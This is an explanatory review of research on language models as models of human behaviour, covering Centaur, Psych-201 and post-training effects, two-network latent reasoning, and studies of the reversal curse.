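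Other critics doubt that Centaur behaves like a person once the task changes. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but reports "wildly implausible behaviour" after simple changes to experiments. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed greatly from people's.

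In a 2026 study covered by Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions in some multiple-choice tasks to "Please choose option A". Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct in the original task. Most people would choose A, so this is a serious failure for a model of people. It suggests that Centaur sometimes relies on patterns in the data without using the instructions. However, Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and did not address Centaur's success with new participants and new experiments.

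Binz and colleagues had not answered Live Science's questions by the time the article appeared. In their next large study, they reported that Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did on tasks outside its training data (average effect size 0.28). This result is evidence against the idea that Centaur had only memorised its training experiments, but it doesn't address the point about instructions, because the test used ordinary transcripts.

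### Psych-201 and the effect of post-training

That study, released in May 2026, uses a larger dataset called Psych-201. Researchers contributed transcripts after a public call, and the dataset covers 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. It includes the human data from the repeated-games paper. Binz led this project too, and Coda-Forno was again one of many co-authors.

Binz and colleagues use the term behavioural alignment for how closely a model's responses resemble people's. They measure it in much the same way as in the Centaur paper. The model reads a transcript up to the point where the person responds, and the measure depends on the probability it gives to the actual response:

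$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(r_i\mid \text{transcript so far}).$$

In one experiment, people press one key if a word exists in English and another if it doesn't. If a participant rejects "bunkpunk" and the model gave that response a probability of 0.8, the response adds 0.22 to the sum. It would add 0.69 if the probability were 0.5. The model matches people more closely when the average over all responses is lower.

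The team compared base models from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, with post-trained versions of the same models. Post-training made the models match people less closely in almost every case. The average effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the spread of the data) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. These effects were very consistent but small, as even 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

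The gap also seems to be growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models pick up human errors and shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them.

Overconfidence is a simpler explanation, but it can't fully explain why post-trained models match people less closely. If it were the only change, the models' most likely answer would still match people's answers as often as it did before post-training, and it matched less often.

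Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and questionnaire results, didn't improve predictions much either (effects between −0.02 and 0.02). This is a problem for researchers who hope to simulate particular people by giving a chatbot a short biography.

### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

CogBench found that models with RLHF were more like people, whereas the 2026 study found that post-training made models less like people. Coda-Forno, Binz and Schulz co-wrote both papers, but the later one neither discusses this contrast nor cites CogBench, though it does say that earlier studies disagree about how human-like language models are.

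The two papers compare different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. CogBench compared models that had RLHF with models that didn't, though some models in the latter group, such as Falcon-40b-instruct, had other kinds of post-training. The 2026 study compared each post-trained model with its own base model and did not isolate the effect of RLHF. Its models were also newer, and all of them were open, so it has no results for assistants such as GPT-4 or Claude.

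The two studies' measures differ just as much. In CogBench, a model plays the game itself and always gives its most likely answer, and the prompt includes its own earlier choices. In the 2026 study, the prompt includes a real person's earlier choices, and the model predicts the next one. If people choose the left machine 60% of the time, a base model that gives "left" a probability of 60% predicts them as well as possible, and a post-trained model that gives it 90% does much worse. Under CogBench's settings, both models would choose left every time and look identical. A model can also be good at continuing someone else's pattern of choices and still play strangely when it makes the choices itself.

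The 2026 study provides stronger evidence than CogBench's on whether post-training makes models less human-like, because it compares versions of the same model and covers far more experiments. CogBench's result is still evidence of how the assistants of early 2024 behaved when they made their own choices, but it can't show that RLHF caused that behaviour.

Neither result shows whether post-training makes models safer or more helpful. Binz and colleagues distinguish behavioural alignment from alignment in AI safety research, which concerns whether a model complies with human preferences and values, although they consider the two related. A model that neglected evidence in the urn task as people do would be better aligned behaviourally but worse at estimating probabilities. *Should we train LLMs to be human*, a response to the study on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that models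 that behave less like people are also worse at understanding what people want. It also points out that some human behaviour may be worth training away.

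## 2025 and 2026: studying what happens inside the models

CogBench showed that models can earn the same score in different ways, but it examined only their choices. In two later papers, written during the stays at Meta and Google DeepMind, Coda-Forno also examined the vectors that models compute before answering. In both papers, a change to the model or its training raised scores, but the most natural explanation was not well supported.

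### A second network for reasoning

A language model that reasons step by step normally writes the steps out. Some researchers have it do this work in latents instead, which are internal vectors that the model uses without writing them out as text. The Meta paper of October 2025 is about whether this work should happen in a separate network.

The design it tests came from Google DeepMind. In *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation*, Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) added a second network, called a coprocessor, to the language model Gemma-2 2B. The coprocessor has the same architecture as the base model, which here means the network that reads the question and writes the answer. As the base model reads, it stores a set of vectors for each word in a cache that it can consult later. The coprocessor reads this cache and produces a fixed number of extra vectors,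 called latents, all at once. The base model then answers with access to both the cache and the latents. Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues trained only the coprocessor for this. With 64 latents, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from 21.4% to 31.4%.

The Meta team compared the two networks to two kinds of thinking that psychologists distinguish, fast and intuitive "System 1" and slow and deliberate "System 2". They then tried two ways of improving communication between the networks. In their version of the original design, the base model receives each latent as a single vector, as if it were one more word. The first change widened this channel by also giving the base model the vectors that the coprocessor computed in its other layers. The second was to train both networks together, so that the base model could learn to use what the coprocessor sends.

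A pair of networks could beat a single frozen model because the two divide the labour, or because they get additional training or computation. The team therefore included a control in which one network does everything, with the same number of extra latent slots and the same training data as the pair. If the control does as well as the pair, a separate reasoning module adds little.

They also compared the pair with Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, in which one network produces latents one after another and feeds each back to itself. All the models learned GSM8K through a curriculum borrowed from Coconut. Training starts with written solutions, then replaces the first step with latents, then the first two steps, and so on. With 12 latents, the accuracies were:

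| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original coprocessor design | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Wider channel, base model frozen | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| Both networks trained together | 31.5% | 38.6% |
| Single-model control | 26.5% | 38.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | not tested |

Training both networks together helped a great deal, but on Qwen-3 the control did just as well. The abstract describes the control as nearly matching the pair, which is fair for Qwen-3 but slightly overstates the control's result on GPT-2, where the pair was five points ahead. The wider channel made GPT-2 worse on this test, although it modestly improved general language modelling.

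The GPT-2 gap is hard to interpret because the jointly trained pair has twice as many trainable parameters as the control. To check whether this mattered, the team trained a single GPT-2 of about 254 million parameters, matching the pair's total, and found that it predicted ordinary text better than the pair did. But they trained all of the larger model together from scratch, whereas the pair joined an already trained base model to a coprocessor that started from random weights, which the team acknowledges put the pair at a disadvantage. The check also measured text prediction, so it doesn't show how a single model of that size would score on GSM8K.

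The curriculum mattered more than the second network. Without the curriculum, the jointly trained GPT-2 pair scored 11.2%. The pair's one practical advantage over Coconut is speed. With 12 latents, Coconut needs about 13 passes through the network and the pair needs three.

These models are small. Each GPT-2 network in the pair has 124 million parameters and each Qwen-3 network has about 600 million, so a larger coprocessor might do something that these could not. The team also had no public code for the original design and was unsure about one detail of its training, so the 16.5% and 22.4% may not reflect its full performance.

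### Why more latents did not help

If each latent handled a different part of a problem, more latents should help with harder problems. The team tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy improved up to eight latents but fell at sixteen.

To find the reason, they examined the latents themselves. For each latent, they identified the directions that accounted for at least 97% of its variation across examples, then measured how much of every other latent's variation lay along them. The average overlap was 98.7% after general training on web text, 93.8% on Countdown and 91.4% on GSM8K with the curriculum. After general training, about two directions out of 768 were enough to describe a typical latent, so the latents mostly varied in the same two ways. The overlap was therefore not just a result of the directions covering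 most of the available space.

To force them apart, the team added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N_L(N_L-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(Z_iZ_j^{\top}\right)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token, and $N_L$ is the number of latents. $Z_i$ is latent $i$ scaled to length 1, so the product $Z_iZ_j^{\top}$ is the cosine of the angle between two latents. Two perpendicular latents add nothing to the penalty. Latents pointing along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a product of 0.8, so if those are the only two latents, the penalty is $0.64\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the latents apart more strongly.

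With $\lambda=3$ and sixteen latents, accuracy on four-number Countdown puzzles rose from 51.1% to 62.6%, and adding latents now helped all the way up to sixteen. The team tested on 1,024 puzzles, so the gain is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of puzzles. The average overlap fell to 55%, so the latents were clearly less redundant, though the paper overstates the result by calling it "non-overlapping".

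The same penalty made no consistent difference on GSM8K, where accuracy stayed around 30%. The team suggests, but did not test, that the curriculum already groups the latents by reasoning step and that pushing apart latents within one step may be counterproductive. When the model was trained on general web text, a stronger penalty made it worse at predicting text. Some overlap in the information latents carry may therefore be useful for everyday language, and a training method that suits puzzles may not suit a general-purpose model.

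Coda-Forno and the Meta team conclude that current two-network designs mostly add computation, but they leave open whether a better training objective could make the division of labour work. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) gives some support for that possibility from a different area. Models using four methods for reasoning about images largely ignored their latents when answering, and the latents became very similar to one another. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on data designed to make the latents useful, it did rely on them.

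### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For facts learned with the name first, the largest model produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time. It never produced the right name from the description, and rated the right name no more likely than a random one. For facts learned with the description first, its accuracy was 96.7% when given the description and 0.1% when given the name.

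GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models don't have this problem when the fact is in the prompt, so the weakness concerns knowledge stored in the weights.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the common summary of the curse, learning "A is B" but not "B is A", can mislead, because swapping two names may produce a false sentence. For example, the proper reverse of "Alice is taller than Bob" is "Bob is shorter than Alice".

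Earlier researchers had reduced the curse by changing the training objective, which is what the model has to predict. In the April 2026 paper, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared three objectives and examined what the successful ones changed. In the example sentence "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", Barrington is the source and the film is the target. With ordinary next-token prediction, the model reads from left to right, so it learns to produce the film after seeing the name but never has to produce the name after seeing the film. With masked language modelling, the model fills in a hidden part of the sentence using the words on both sides, so it sometimes sees "___ directed A Journey Through Time" and has to supply the name.

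The third objective is a similar exercise for a model that processes text from left to right. The model is given the sentence with a gap and learns to predict the complete sentence after it, word by word. When it reaches the name, it has already processed the reference to the film in the version with the gap.

During training, many of the other facts appeared in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. The test facts appeared only in the forward direction. Ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero on the reverse questions. The other two objectives did much better:

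| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Next-token prediction with masking | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal (three-symbol artificial facts) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity (facts like the one about Barrington) | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the team still hid other parts of the sentence but never the source, and reversal failed completely. Even a model that can read in both directions had to be trained to produce the source, because seeing both names together was not enough.

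A related experiment supported the same point about the forward direction. The team trained a masked model without ever hiding the target, then asked it to complete the forward sentence. Its accuracy was 0%, even though the target had been visible in every training example. The team suggests that post-training might have a similar effect, because it often counts only errors in the answer and not those in the user's question, but they did not test this.

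The table is weaker evidence about which of the two masking methods is better. On the two language datasets, masked language modelling used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, while the left-to-right method used Gemma-3 4B. These models differ in size, design and earlier training, so the gap may not be due to the objective.

### One fact or two entries?

A model that answers in both directions might have learned one fact that it can use either way, or it might have stored a separate entry for the reverse question. Both would produce the same answers, so the team looked at the model's internal states.

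The team first ruled out the simpler explanation that the model had only learned to associate the two names. If it had, it would answer with the source whenever the target appeared, whatever the sentence. The team put the target where the source should be, as in "glon are more dangerous than ___". The successful models never answered "femp", so they were using the direction of the relation.

Next, the team compared the model's internal states just before it gave the missing name in the forward and reverse versions of 20 facts. They used cosine distance, which measures how much two vectors differ in direction. The two versions of a fact remained far apart. In the masked model, a fact was about as far from its own reverse as from an unrelated fact.

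This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The model is about to produce the film in the forward version and Barrington in the reverse version, so the states would probably differ even if both drew on a single stored fact.

Another test looked for a consistent link between the forward and reverse versions of a fact. In some language models, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If a model had a general way of reversing facts, the step from a fact to its reverse might also be similar across facts. The team subtracted the reverse state from the forward state and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to distinguish the resulting differences from those between two separate facts.

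For the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. For the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer from these results and the distances that both models store the two directions as separate entries.

The results are less consistent about how the entries are organised. In the distance analysis, facts about the same source cluster more strongly in the left-to-right model, but the probe and the paper's discussion suggest that they cluster more strongly in the masked model. The main conclusion doesn't depend on which is right, but the claim that the two training objectives organise knowledge differently needs more work.

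The team acknowledges that the classifier detects only linear patterns, so a more complicated transformation could still connect the two entries. A more direct test would be to change one direction of a fact inside the model and see whether the other direction changes too. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which editing a model's forward answer could leave its reverse answer unchanged. That fits the idea of separate entries, although it is not a test of the models Coda-Forno trained.

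### Ways around the curse

Arslan Chaudhry, who co-wrote the reversal curse paper, also worked on a different approach to the same weakness. In April 2026, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash invented facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering. On questions that required combining two learned facts, it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts not used in the reasoning training.

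Strict reversals remained difficult. In one successful example, the model had to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It went through people it had learned about, recalled what each had done, and rejected those that didn't fit. Each check uses the forward direction, from name to description, so the model gets around the curse. This works only if the model generates the right name, which would presumably be much harder with everyone it has read about than with the 120 names in the dataset. Accuracy on a single attempt was low, and well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning failed even with 16 attempts.

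*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* proposes the much simpler remedy of adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences reduced the curse in left-to-right models, and the paper proves that they can do so even in a transformer with a single layer. They make the model practise producing "Alice", but never from "Bob". Coda-Forno and colleagues had concluded that a model must practise producing the source from the target, a condition that held in their own experiments but may be too strict as a general rule. Still, practice at producing the name can't be enough by itself, because ordinary fine-tuning failed even when Chaudhry and colleagues had their model produce random names from the dataset during training.

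*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* suggests that the curse arises because transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle its representations with those of other concepts. This explanation could be compatible with separate entries for the two directions, but it is a separate explanation and does not respond to Coda-Forno's paper.

Neither of Coda-Forno's two papers seems to have drawn a direct reply so far. The bibliography page *Julian Coda-Forno* lists both only as preprints, but the website of ICLR, a major machine learning conference, includes the reversal curse paper in the 2026 programme. The entry doesn't specify a track, and the paper is short enough that it may have been a workshop contribution. The Meta paper isn't listed on the ICLR website.
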